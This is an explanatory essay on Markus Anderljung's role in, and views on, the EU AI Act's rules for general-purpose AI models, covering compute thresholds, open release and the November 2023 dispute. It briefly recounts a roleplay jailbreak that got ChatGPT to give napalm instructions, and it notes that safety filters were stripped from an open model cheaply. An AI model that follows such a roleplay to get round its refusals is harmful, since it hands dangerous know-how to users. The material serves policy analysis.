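# Markus Anderljung on the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models

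## The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models and Anderljung's part in them

Markus Anderljung is a policy researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit that studies how governments and companies should handle increasingly capable AI. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the world's first comprehensive AI law. Part of it covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and other chatbots. In 2023, while the EU was negotiating the Act, Anderljung argued publicly for binding rules on the most advanced models. From the autumn of 2024 he helped to draft the Code of Practice, a voluntary EU document that sets out how companies can meet their duties under the Act. This involvement makes his view of the law more informative than most commentary, but also harder to separate from the text he helped to draft.

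### Roles and authorship

Before working on policy at GovAI, Anderljung was a senior consultant at EY Sweden, according to his Lawfare biography. He was GovAI's deputy director and then its Head of Policy, the title he held when his first long study of the AI Act appeared in August 2022. He spent much of that year on secondment to the UK Cabinet Office, advising on Britain's approach to regulating AI, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that interviewed him for its podcast. He later became Director of Policy and Research, according to GovAI's page on him, and in 2026 GovAI's *Team* page listed him as Principal Researcher.

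Anderljung's formal role in the EU's rules began with the drafting of the Code, which ran from autumn 2024 to July 2025. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises model providers, organised the work in four groups under independent chairs and vice-chairs. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from March 2025, lists Anderljung as vice-chair of Working Group 4, which covered how companies govern risk internally.

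Very little of Anderljung's work on the Act is his alone. His remarks on panels and in interviews come closest. Nearly all his papers have co-authors, and although he is committed to what a joint paper says, he might not have put it that way himself. The Code is even weaker evidence of his own views, because chairs and vice-chairs rewrote it over several rounds in response to comments from companies, governments and civil society. Any given measure could be a compromise that he accepted without much liking it. Papers by GovAI colleagues are evidence of their views, not his.

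### A law about uses

The Commission's original proposal, of April 2021, regulated AI by its use. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, summarised its four levels of risk. The proposal banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. It allowed "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, exam grading, medical devices and the running of power and water supplies, only after the producer showed that the system met requirements on matters including data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. For chatbots and deepfakes, it imposed a lighter duty to tell people that they were dealing with AI. It placed no new obligations on other uses.

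This works well enough for a tool built for one purpose. A program that ranks job applicants is a hiring system from the day someone designs it, so its maker knows which rules apply. But a large language model has many possible uses. Its developer might sell access to thousands of customers, one of whom uses it to write advertising copy while another uses it to summarise candidates' answers in a hiring process. Under the 2021 text, the second customer would be running a high-risk system and would have to document how the model had been trained and vouch for its accuracy, despite not having trained it and perhaps not knowing what data went into it. The developer, who did know, would have no obligations unless it offered the model for a high-risk purpose itself.

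The proposal also had no obvious way to adapt. The Commission could add high-risk uses to the list over time, but only within the eight areas the list already covered, such as education and law enforcement. A model could become far more capable without triggering any change to the list.

### Three overlapping kinds of model

The debate over how to fill this gap used three terms, which people often treat as interchangeable.

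A *foundation model* is a model that a developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. This was the usual term in the 2023 negotiations. BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, is an early example. Other developers adapted it to tasks such as sorting reviews or ranking search results.

The final Act uses the legal term *general-purpose AI model* for a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, would very probably qualify, since a user could get it to translate, summarise or answer questions just by typing a request. BERT is also a foundation model, but it very probably would not qualify, because it does little of use until someone has trained it further for a particular job.

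In the white paper that Anderljung and more than twenty co-authors published in July 2023, a *frontier AI model* is a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. A model that could talk a non-expert through making a biological weapon would qualify, but GPT-3 would not, despite its wide range of abilities. Nearly all frontier models would also count as general-purpose models under the Act. However, the Act's definition leaves out models that a company is still using only for research and development before putting them on the market, and a model can be dangerous at that stage.

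The Act's nearest legal category to a "frontier" model is a general-purpose model with *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. Anderljung's own use of "frontier" has shifted slightly. Under the 2023 definition, a model remains frontier for as long as it could do serious harm. The abstract of *From Principles to Rules*, a later paper he co-authored, describes frontier systems as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a model stops being frontier when competitors overtake it.

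### From proposal to enforcement

The Act took more than three years to pass and another two to become enforceable against model providers.

- **21 April 2021:** The Commission published its proposal, which had no rules for general-purpose models.
- **6 December 2022:** The Council, where member states' governments sit, agreed its position and brought "general purpose AI systems" into the text.
- **14 June 2023:** The European Parliament adopted its own position, with duties for providers of foundation models.
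- **9 December 2023:** Negotiators reached a deal, a few weeks after a dispute over whether to regulate models at all had nearly sunk it.
- **1 August 2024:** The Act entered into force.
- **10 July 2025:** The Commission published the final Code of Practice.
- **2 August 2025:** The duties of model providers began to apply.
- **2 August 2026:** The Commission gained the power to enforce them.

The resulting law has two tiers. All providers of general-purpose models must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported. Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce those risks. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

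The Code follows the same division, with two chapters for all providers and a third, on safety and security, only for the upper tier. Signing is voluntary, but ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that took part in the drafting consultations, describes the Code in its *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) as the default way to demonstrate compliance. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed it.

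Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers that ignore their duties up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). These powers apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. The AI Omnibus, a set of amendments on which Parliament and Council reached political agreement in May 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk uses to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The rules on general-purpose models, which were not in the 2021 proposal, therefore became enforceable sixteen months before the first of the high-risk rules, which had been the proposal's centrepiece.

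### The Brussels Effect report

Anderljung's first substantial work on the Act was a report on whether EU rules on AI would change how companies and governments behave elsewhere. He wrote it with Charlotte Siegmann, then a predoctoral fellow in economics at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. They contributed equally and randomised the order of their names. The report built on the work of the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who coined the phrase "Brussels Effect" for the spread of EU regulation beyond the EU's borders.

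Siegmann and Anderljung separate two ways in which this can happen. In a *de facto* effect companies change what they sell abroad although no foreign law has changed. A company first decides whether the EU market is worth keeping under the new rules. If it stays, it has to build a compliant product, and it then decides whether to sell that product everywhere or to maintain a second version for the rest of the world. It will sell one version if, outside the EU,

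R_c − V_c > R_n − V_n − F − D

Here R_c is revenue from the compliant product and V_c is the running cost of keeping it compliant. On the other side, R_n is revenue from the non-compliant version and V_n is its running compliance cost. F is the fixed cost of meeting other countries' rules, and D is the cost of maintaining two products. The fixed cost of meeting the EU's rules appears on neither side because the company has already paid it.

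Five conditions make this outcome more likely:

- The EU market is large, and a few multinational firms supply it.
- The EU's rules are stricter than other countries' in at least some respect.
- The EU has the expertise to write workable rules and the capacity to enforce them.
- Demand and supply do not shrink much when the rules raise costs or change the product.
- Separate versions cost more than a single one.

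The last condition depends on how early in production the two versions have to diverge, which the report calls "forking". Telling users that they are talking to a chatbot takes one line of text, which a company can show only to Europeans. Similarly, Tesla used a software update to cut back its Autopilot features in Europe. But if compliance means collecting different data and retraining a model, the company has to pay for its most expensive step twice. The report puts the cost of training GPT-3 at about $4.6 million, which was already a reason to avoid training it again.

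A *de jure* effect occurs when other governments adopt EU-inspired law. They may copy it because they think it is good, or because the EU promotes it in standards bodies and negotiations. Companies that already comply may lobby for matching rules at home, so that local rivals face the same burden. The EU may also apply pressure through trade conditions. Siegmann and Anderljung found the first two routes plausible for AI and the last implausible at the time. They knew of only one EU measure, an environmental management scheme, that had demonstrably spread through such lobbying. They thought China was more likely than the United States to adopt EU-style rules, though probably not rules that bind the state.

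The rules for general-purpose systems were still changing when the report was written. It notes that the original proposal did not mention these systems and that two Council presidencies then proposed conflicting approaches. Slovenia's text, of November 2021, would have left them out of the high-risk class unless their providers explicitly intended them for high-risk uses. France's text, of May 2022, would have applied some of the high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that others might put to a high-risk use, with exemptions for smaller firms and for providers that ruled out such uses in their instructions.

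Siegmann and Anderljung judged a de facto effect likely for some of these systems if something like the French text became law. Even without that text, they saw pressure on developers to comply. Customers might require compliance by contract, it might help a developer's reputation, and the developer might want to enter a high-risk market itself. But a provider could forbid high-risk uses, as OpenAI did at the time for decisions about credit and employment. Customers might also meet the requirements themselves by training the model further or filtering its outputs, in which case the developer would not need to change the underlying model.

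The overall conclusion was tentative, and other scholars have read the same law differently. Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, argued in *The EU AI Act will have global impact* that the effect would be limited, and Almada and Radu (2024) argued in *The Brussels Side-Effect* that the Act can even reduce the global reach of EU policy. The law also changed a good deal after the forecast, so the forecast can't count as a prediction about the two tiers of model duties. Its reasoning still partly applies to them. Duties on the model itself apply at the earliest point in the chain, where making separate versions costs most, and a company that has assessed a model's risks for the EU has little reason to repeat the work or discard it elsewhere. The company could still delay the model's release in Europe or not release it there at all.

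The two authors concluded that mistakes in the Act would spread beyond the EU. They urged EU policymakers to take special care and to make the law adaptable to much more capable AI. Anderljung repeated the point in a debate with Engler on 9 November 2022, three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung hosted the debate and published the transcript as *The Brussels effect* (2022). Anderljung thought the EU was making too much of being first. No other jurisdiction was about to produce anything comparable, he argued, so the EU could take its time.

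A listener asked whether the uncertainty over foundation models meant that the EU was regulating too early. Anderljung conceded that the EU was trying to regulate something that was still changing, but guessed that "at some point, we will need regulation that specifically targets foundation models". He said such models might come to resemble utilities, and poor cybersecurity in one of them would then harm everything built on it. He thought the Council's latest text was "maybe" moving in the right direction. Engler called that text deeply confused because it lacked a usable definition and abandoned the Act's focus on risk by treating the mere existence of these models as dangerous. He wanted the company that chose a high-risk use to carry most of the responsibility and to have a right to the information it needed from the model's developer. Anderljung agreed with much of this. He said that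 "general purpose AI systems" were "probably the wrong regulatory target" and that a model's place in the supply chain mattered more.

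## Whether the law should regulate models or only their uses

In November 2022, Anderljung guessed that foundation models would eventually need their own rules. A year later the EU had drafted such rules, but its three biggest economies nearly got them removed.

### The breakdown of November 2023

The Parliament's position of June 2023 brought the term "foundation model" into the draft law, in a new Article 28b. It gave every provider of such a model duties, regardless of how anyone used the model. On 24 October, in a trilogue (a negotiation between Parliament, Council and Commission), the Parliament gave up on equal duties for all and moved towards a tiered approach, according to Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*

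Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency, turned this into a draft text on 5 November. All providers would have had to document what their models could and could not do, and to show that they complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also have had to register them in a public EU database, assess their systemic risks and undergo audits. The main remaining disagreement seemed to be over who would define "most powerful". The Council wanted the Commission to do it within 18 months of the law entering into force, while the Parliament wanted the criteria in the Act itself.

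At a meeting of a Council working group on 9 November, Germany, France and Italy opposed any rules for foundation models. The Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. On 18 November the three governments circulated a joint paper, as Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported.

Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) instead proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would have to produce a model card, a document describing how a model works and its limits. It might give the number of parameters, the intended use, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. A governance body could check the cards, and companies could report one another's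 breaches to it. There would be no sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements during an observation period and did not correct the breaches, a system of sanctions could follow, but only after an impact assessment.

Axel Voss, a German member of the Parliament, rejected the proposal. "We cannot close our eyes to the risks," he wrote in a post quoted in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023). Voss argued that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which the Parliament was already asking for.

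On 19 November the Commission offered a compromise that kept two tiers but softened the duties. It also added non-binding codes of practice to help companies show compliance, an early version of the idea behind the Code of Practice. Talks on 27 November still ended without progress, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. Negotiators reached a deal in December, after a 36-hour session. It contained binding rules instead of a voluntary commitment, which Fox (2023) welcomed in *Base model regulation in the AI Act*.

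### The governments' reasons

The three governments argued mainly on principle that the AI Act was supposed to regulate applications of AI, and that the risks lay there rather than in the technology. They would accept rules for general-purpose *systems*, meaning products people can use, such as ChatGPT, but not for the underlying models, such as GPT-4.

Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, made the same argument in a statement reproduced by Willison (2023). "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage," he wrote. He compared language models to the programming language C, which is not regulated even though people can write malware in it. Governments instead ban the malware and strengthen the networks, and Mensch saw nothing in the behaviour of language models that called for a different approach. The governments also objected to writing "un-tested norms" into law, a description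 that fit any rule for foundation models in 2023.

The three governments were also concerned about European industry. Mistral and its German counterpart Aleph Alpha feared that duties on models would put them at a disadvantage just as they were starting to catch up with American and Chinese rivals. Lighter rules for smaller firms did not satisfy the governments either. According to The Decoder, they worried that customers would trust smaller European providers less if a code bound only the big, mostly American ones.

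National champions clearly played a part in this. Aleph Alpha had money from SAP and Bosch, and Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder who had been France's digital economy minister until the year before, led the company's lobbying, as Meyer pointed out. That may explain the governments' change of position, but it doesn't make their argument wrong. European businesses also disagreed with one another. The trade association DigitalEurope opposed a two-tier regime, while the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller firms, wanted requirements on foundation models, according to Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on such models. Without them, firms that build on other companies' models would carry more of the duties themselves.

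### What Anderljung had already conceded

Anderljung is not known to have commented publicly on the joint paper during the weeks of the dispute. The position described here is therefore inferred from what he said before and after it, mainly in the July 2023 white paper, an interview with 80,000 Hours that month, and an article in Lawfare in January 2024, a month after the deal. The white paper includes a note that its listed authors need not endorse every claim in it.

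Anderljung had accepted much of Mensch's argument before Mensch made it. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (March 2023), Anderljung and Hazell asked when society should restrict what AI can do, or who has access to it, instead of dealing with the harm afterwards. They called restrictions on capabilities "often a blunt tool". A developer can't tell whether a question about breaking into a network comes from a criminal or from someone paid to secure it. Measures closer to the harm can take more of the facts into account, and they thought such measures might generally be preferable.

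They proposed weighing any measure by multiplying two ratios:

- **Value ratio:** (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)
- **Targetedness ratio:** (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses wrongly caught) × (average effect on the misuses caught ÷ average effect on the uses caught)

A measure is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than the value it destroys. Suppose a filter blocks 80% of misuses and 2% of legitimate uses, giving it a targetedness ratio of 40. Ignoring the cost of running it, the filter is worthwhile if the total harm from misuse exceeds a fortieth of the total value of legitimate use. For most software, the harm is too small and the available measures too crude to justify intervening early. Anderljung and Hazell thought restrictions could be warranted when later measures would not be enough, the potential harm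 was high and a targeted restriction was available.

Anderljung and Hazell discussed the case of a drug-discovery program. Two researchers reversed its settings so that it rewarded toxicity, and within hours the program, running on a 2015 laptop, had listed over 40,000 toxins. Anderljung and Hazell favoured limiting access to such programs, but thought controls outside AI, such as screening orders for chemical synthesis, probably mattered more.

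### Three problems, tried on one model

So the disagreement with the three governments was about whether some models are exceptions, dangerous enough that rules on use come too late. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, gave three reasons to think so. An imaginary case helps to test them. A company trains a general-purpose model, tests it, finds nothing alarming and publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Three months later a hobbyist connects it to ordinary software tools and discovers that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in the systems that run water plants.

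**Dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly.** Developers can predict fairly well that a bigger model will get better at its training task, such as guessing the next word, but they are much worse at predicting which practical skills will come with that. In the interview, Anderljung gave the example of arithmetic, which models did very poorly and then quite suddenly could do. Some researchers dispute whether such jumps are real, as the white paper acknowledges. But the argument holds even without sudden jumps, because people also find new abilities in existing models. GPT-3 had been widely available to researchers for nine months before anyone discovered how much better it did when asked to think step by step, according to Anderljung and Korinek's Lawfare article, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2024).

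In the water-plant case, the company could have said in good faith that its model was safe. Rules on use would not have helped, since the plants never installed the model and the attacker was already breaking the law. But the company's good faith is also a problem for Anderljung's side, because if its own tests missed the ability, tests required by law might have missed it too. The white paper admits that exhaustive testing is nearly impossible, so it also asks developers to keep monitoring their models after release.

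**Deployed models are hard to control.** Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find ways around the refusals. In April 2023 one user got ChatGPT to give instructions for making napalm by asking it to play a dead grandmother telling a bedtime story. A company that runs a model on its own servers can respond by fixing the weakness, banning the user or withdrawing the model. The company in the example has given up all of these options. Anderljung and Korinek cited a study in which researchers removed the safety filters from one of Meta's open models for less than $200.

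**Capabilities spread and nobody can recall them.** Training an advanced model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one is vastly cheaper, so far more people can misuse a model than could build one. A model can also spread without being published. Meta gave researchers restricted access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. Thieves could also steal a model before its developer releases it. After the hobbyist's discovery, regulators can fine the company and the water plants can patch their software, but every copy of the model will still work.

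The first two premises show that harm is possible and hard to prevent, but the argument depends mostly on the third, that the most important decision, whether to publish the weights, is made before any rule on use applies. If Mensch's comparison with C fails, it fails because of this last premise. Governments can leave C unregulated because banning malware and securing networks works well enough. Anderljung doubted that similar measures would work well enough for a model that could give many people the means to cause a catastrophe.

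Anderljung and Korinek wrote that regulating how AI is used, as close as possible to the harm, can address many of the problems, and that many harmful uses are already illegal. They also wanted rules on development and release, and compared the combination to aviation, where a regulator approves the aircraft and other rules cover who may fly it and how airlines maintain it.

In 2023, the case for regulating models was weakest on evidence, because it rested on a forecast about the next generation. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that the models then in use did not appear to have capabilities this dangerous, and a government that doubted the forecast had good reason to wait. Anderljung and Korinek also named developments that would move them closer to the three governments' position. If smaller, potentially open models came to dominate, regulators might have to concentrate on use, and if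 AI turned out to be less risky than expected, they might have to reduce the burdens.

### Competition and self-regulation

The joint paper accepted all three problems but mostly left companies to solve them. Anderljung objected that competition limits what a well-meaning company can do. If competition determined what companies built and released, he told 80,000 Hours, the result would be "far from optimal", and he expected Google and Microsoft to be "at each other's throats". Anderljung and Korinek added that a company that has spent a fortune on training a model has a strong financial incentive to release it widely, even without adequate safeguards. They also thought the recent turmoil on OpenAI's board had exposed the shortcomings of self-regulation.

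He did see a use for voluntary standards, which the white paper describes as a first step that regulators can later build on. The joint paper also left room for later sanctions. But according to the white paper, self-regulation alone will likely be insufficient for frontier models, and probably for the best foundation models of 2023 as well.

The water-plant example shows why the order matters. The company could have filled in its model card truthfully, including the red-teaming results, and still published the weights without breaking any transparency requirement, let alone repeatedly. Waiting for a pattern of breaches makes sense when each one does limited damage, but it makes much less sense when a single release could be very harmful and irreversible.

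Anderljung was less certain about the governments' complaint over untested norms than his papers suggest. In the interview, he worried that early standards would become fixed and then prove too weak for later risks. He would have introduced a regime for frontier models that day if he could. But if guaranteed a choice between introducing it then and a year later, he said, "Maybe I would say a year from now, but I'm not confident."

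### Open release

If release can't be undone, should developers publish the weights of powerful models at all? Anderljung's answer depends on the model. The white paper calls open release potentially "an important public good" because it makes AI cheaper and lets academics study large models and hold developers to account. For frontier models, it suggests that developers withhold the weights until they can show that release is safe, much as security researchers keep a flaw secret until the affected company has had time to fix it. In January 2024 Anderljung and Korinek advised "great restraint".

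He also co-wrote *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), a longer study with more than twenty authors and, again, a note that they need not endorse all of it. Seger and colleagues agreed with the common view that openness has mostly made software safer, because many people can find and fix its flaws, but they expected this to hold less well for highly capable models. Flaws in a model take a lot of work to find and are often hard to fix. Even when a developer issues a corrected version, nobody has to install it, and someone who wants to exploit the flaw has a reason to keep the old one.

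The study concluded that some future models would be too risky to release openly, "at least initially". It recommended alternatives such as releasing a model in stages or giving researchers and auditors special access, and called for governments to enforce safety measures when the stakes were high enough. Staged release would also have helped in the water-plant case, because the model would still have been on the company's servers when the hobbyist made the discovery, and the company could have shut off access.

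### The burden on smaller firms

Anderljung answers the innovation objection by arguing that the rules would affect very few companies. He and Korinek expected the computing power for a frontier model to soon cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so rules aimed at such models would likely cover only a "handful of well-resourced companies" and place few or no burdens on anyone else. Anderljung also told 80,000 Hours that a rule should apply to any model put on a market, wherever it was trained, so American companies selling in the EU would have faced the same duties as European ones.

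Stanford CRFM's analysis gave some outside support to the claim that costs would be modest. It reviewed transparency duties for all commercial providers and judged that most would add "minimal" cost, though describing training data and explaining risks would cost somewhat more. The analysis left out the cost of lawyers. CRFM couldn't estimate the cost of the heavier duties for high-impact models, but expected it to be small compared with the cost of building such a model.

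This answers the objection for a start-up that adapts someone else's model, but less well for Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which wanted to join the handful of firms. Aleph Alpha had just secured a $500 million funding commitment, the scale at which Anderljung expected the rules to start to matter. His reply also doesn't address the governments' fear that customers would trust exempt firms less, and narrower rules would, if anything, set the covered firms further apart.

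Anderljung conceded part of this. He and Korinek wrote that heavier burdens on developers of the most advanced systems may leave that market more concentrated. They wanted governments to subsidise smaller developers, for example by giving them access to computing power, and to use antitrust law against companies that abused their position. The white paper also warns that regulation can strengthen incumbents. Several of its authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so a sceptic might well have suspected that its proposals favoured those companies.

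In the interview Anderljung called fears of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to its own benefit, real but "a bit overblown". The AI company leaders he had talked to seemed to him to believe what they said about the risks. He suggested waiting periods for people moving between companies and regulators, and an open rule-making process with many outside participants. He thought that making developers liable in court for harm would be harder for an industry to capture, but would not be enough by itself. In his view, regulation would still reduce competition somewhat, and governments had to weigh that loss against the risks they wanted to reduce.

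## Which models the Act treats as posing systemic risk

Anderljung answered worries about cost by saying that rules for the most advanced models would apply to only a handful of rich companies. Whether the AI Act works that way depends on Article 51, which sets out when a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk.

### How Article 51 works

Article 51 can apply only to general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* summarises the rule of thumb from the Commission's July 2025 guidelines. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP (floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

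The Act treats a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Benchmarks and other technical tests can establish this, according to the legal text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*. Nobody can test a model before it exists, so the article's most practical provision is its presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

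A provider whose model crosses this threshold, or will cross it, must notify the Commission within two weeks. It can use the notification to argue that its model is an exception, for example because the model lags well behind the best ones despite the compute used to train it. The extra duties apply unless and until the Commission informs the provider that it accepts the argument.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data, types of input and output, and number of users. The panel's members were only appointed in June 2026, according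 to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026).

The Commission must change the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, but Article 51 sets no deadline for doing so. The Commission makes the change through a delegated act, a type of secondary law that Parliament or the Council can block.

### Where the line falls

A common approximation shows which models are above the line:

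training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the small pieces of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it. Leading models seem to use around 15 trillion tokens, according to Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. With that much data:

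- A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the line.
- A model with 400 billion parameters needs about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the line but below 10^26.

A model crosses the line at roughly 110 billion parameters, but the amount of training data also matters. A 70-billion-parameter model would cross it if its developer trained it on 24 trillion tokens.

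In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler, two of Anderljung's colleagues at GovAI, estimated that renting chips for a final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26. The full cost would be higher, because they assumed a low rental price and left out staff and earlier experiments. Still, these figures are far below the hundreds of millions of dollars that Anderljung and Korinek had in mind when they predicted that rules would affect only a handful of companies. That prediction fits a threshold of 10^26 FLOP much better than the EU's threshold of 10^25.

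### Anderljung's higher line

In his July 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Anderljung said the proposed rules should cover models trained with more compute than most current systems, and gave a threshold of "at least" 10^26 FLOP. Above all, he wanted regulation in place for the next generation of leading models and perhaps the one after it.

The EU's 10^25 threshold also covered the existing generation of models. As of July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of no model officially reported to have reached 10^26. But one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, had officially passed 10^25, and outside estimates put GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra above it too. The white paper had acknowledged that models of this generation did not appear dangerous enough to count as frontier models.

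Anderljung did not object to the EU's lower compute threshold when it appeared. In January 2024, he and Korinek mentioned both the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's executive order on AI and the 10^25 threshold in the EU's draft, and called targeting models by compute "a first step". They argued that the target would need continual refinement because compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, which is itself only a proxy for the risk.

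Both steps can go wrong. A developer might spend 10^25 FLOP on poor data and produce a mediocre model. Another might train a model that is excellent at translation but poses little danger. Anderljung and Korinek wanted the target to eventually reflect the data used to train a model, how widely people use it, and whether it is likely to have particular dangerous capabilities. Annex XIII covers all of these in some form, but they matter mainly when the Commission decides on an individual model.

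The gap between Anderljung's threshold and the EU's matters less than it seems because the law took so long to apply. The Lawfare article cited an estimate that the compute used for notable AI systems was growing 4.2-fold each year. At that rate, compute would have grown about elevenfold in the 20 months between the political deal of December 2023 and August 2025, when providers' duties began. A threshold set at the level of GPT-4's generation would therefore have been about one generation behind when it took effect, and the next-generation models that worried Anderljung most would have been well above it.

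The drawback of the lower threshold was that it would also cover a growing number of weaker models. Anderljung is not known to have said whether he thought the lower threshold was worth this drawback. The Lawfare article suggests that he might have started with a higher one, at least in the United States, where he and Korinek thought disclosure duties might at first apply only to models above the 10^26 threshold.

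### Absolute and relative capability

Whether the threshold should now move depends on what makes a model dangerous, and Anderljung's two definitions of "frontier" point to different answers. The 2023 white paper defines the term only by the harm a model could do, while *From Principles to Rules* defines it relative to the best models of the day. The policy conclusions that follow are inferences from these definitions, not positions he is known to have taken on Article 51.

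If a model's danger depends on its absolute abilities, more efficient training is a reason not to raise the compute threshold. Suppose that better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. A developer could then achieve with 10^25 FLOP in 2026 what would have taken 8 × 10^25 in 2023. That is close to the 10^26 at which Anderljung wanted rules to begin, so the EU's unchanged threshold would by then be near his original proposal, and a few years later it would be too high.

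If a model's danger depends on how far it lags behind the best models, the threshold for systemic risk should rise as those models improve. Anderljung and Korinek wanted models that find software flaws to be used to fix those flaws before hackers get access to the models. If defenders have used a better model to find and repair everything an older one can find, the older one is no longer much of a threat. This argument works less well for biological weapons. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would remain dangerous after a better one came out, unless the better one also helped to produce vaccines or detect outbreaks. Whether the threshold should rise may therefore depend on the risk.

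The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities is relative. Heim and Koessler read it as referring to models at or above the frontier at any given time, because a definition tied to a fixed date would have named it. On this reading, the compute threshold has to change as the frontier moves. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, question the definition itself, seeing no clear reason why large-scale manipulation or discrimination should count as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models.

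Their objection also applies to the dangers that Anderljung emphasised. A provider could argue that its model should be exempt because competitors have overtaken it, even if the model is no safer than before. But while the Commission leaves the threshold unchanged, such a model remains covered unless its provider wins that argument. The fixed threshold has therefore brought the law closer to Anderljung's 2023 definition than the Act's wording would suggest.

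### Whether the Commission will move the line

In April 2026, the journalist Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to cross the threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

Earlier signals were mixed. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), based on an internal Commission document, listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that the same document gave low priority to the criteria for designating individual models. When the scientific panel met in November, the topics for its initial work included evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control, but the Commission's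 account of the meeting does not mention the threshold. The Commission is not known to have changed the threshold.

If danger is relative, having tens of models above the threshold is a good reason to raise it, since most of them will be well behind the best. If danger is absolute, the number of models matters only because each new one adds to the work of companies and regulators. Heim and Koessler take that burden seriously. As chips get cheaper, more small developers can afford to train models above a fixed threshold, but a model trained with a given amount of compute does not become any more dangerous. They think the Act may confuse the added burden with added danger when it lists "increased hardware efficiency" as a reason to adjust the threshold.

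Heim and Koessler also describe a threshold that adjusts automatically, for example by staying a factor of ten below the largest training run to date. If the largest run used 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^26. The Commission would then not have to revise the number whenever the frontier moved. But models would fall below the threshold simply because someone had built a bigger one, which makes sense only if a model's danger depends on how it compares with the largest models. Heim and Koessler would let regulators override even an automatic threshold as they learn more about the risks.

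### Compute as a first filter

Some critics think compute is a poor measure of risk, so a better threshold would not solve the problem. Hacker and colleagues argue that a compute threshold can miss smaller systems deeply embedded in critical infrastructure while covering huge models that few people rely on. Caputo argues that the link between training compute and capability is weakening. Companies increasingly improve their models through "reasoning", in which a model does extra computation while working on an answer, and a count of training compute may leave this out.

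Heim and Koessler concede much of this, calling compute "a very crude proxy" for risk, but they defend the threshold only as a way to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will need before they start, so a regulator can act early. Compute is also easy to calculate, and cloud companies could help to verify the figure without seeing a developer's secrets. The threshold is hard to evade, because a developer that cuts compute while using the same methods will get a weaker model.

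Tests of a model's abilities are a better guide to its risks, but they lack most of these advantages. They are possible only once training has begun, and companies can choose tests that make a model look harmless. Heim and Koessler would therefore use compute to decide which models to examine, and the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. They compare this to the EU's Digital Services Act, under which a platform with 45 million monthly users has to assess its systemic risks even if no one has shown it to be harmful.

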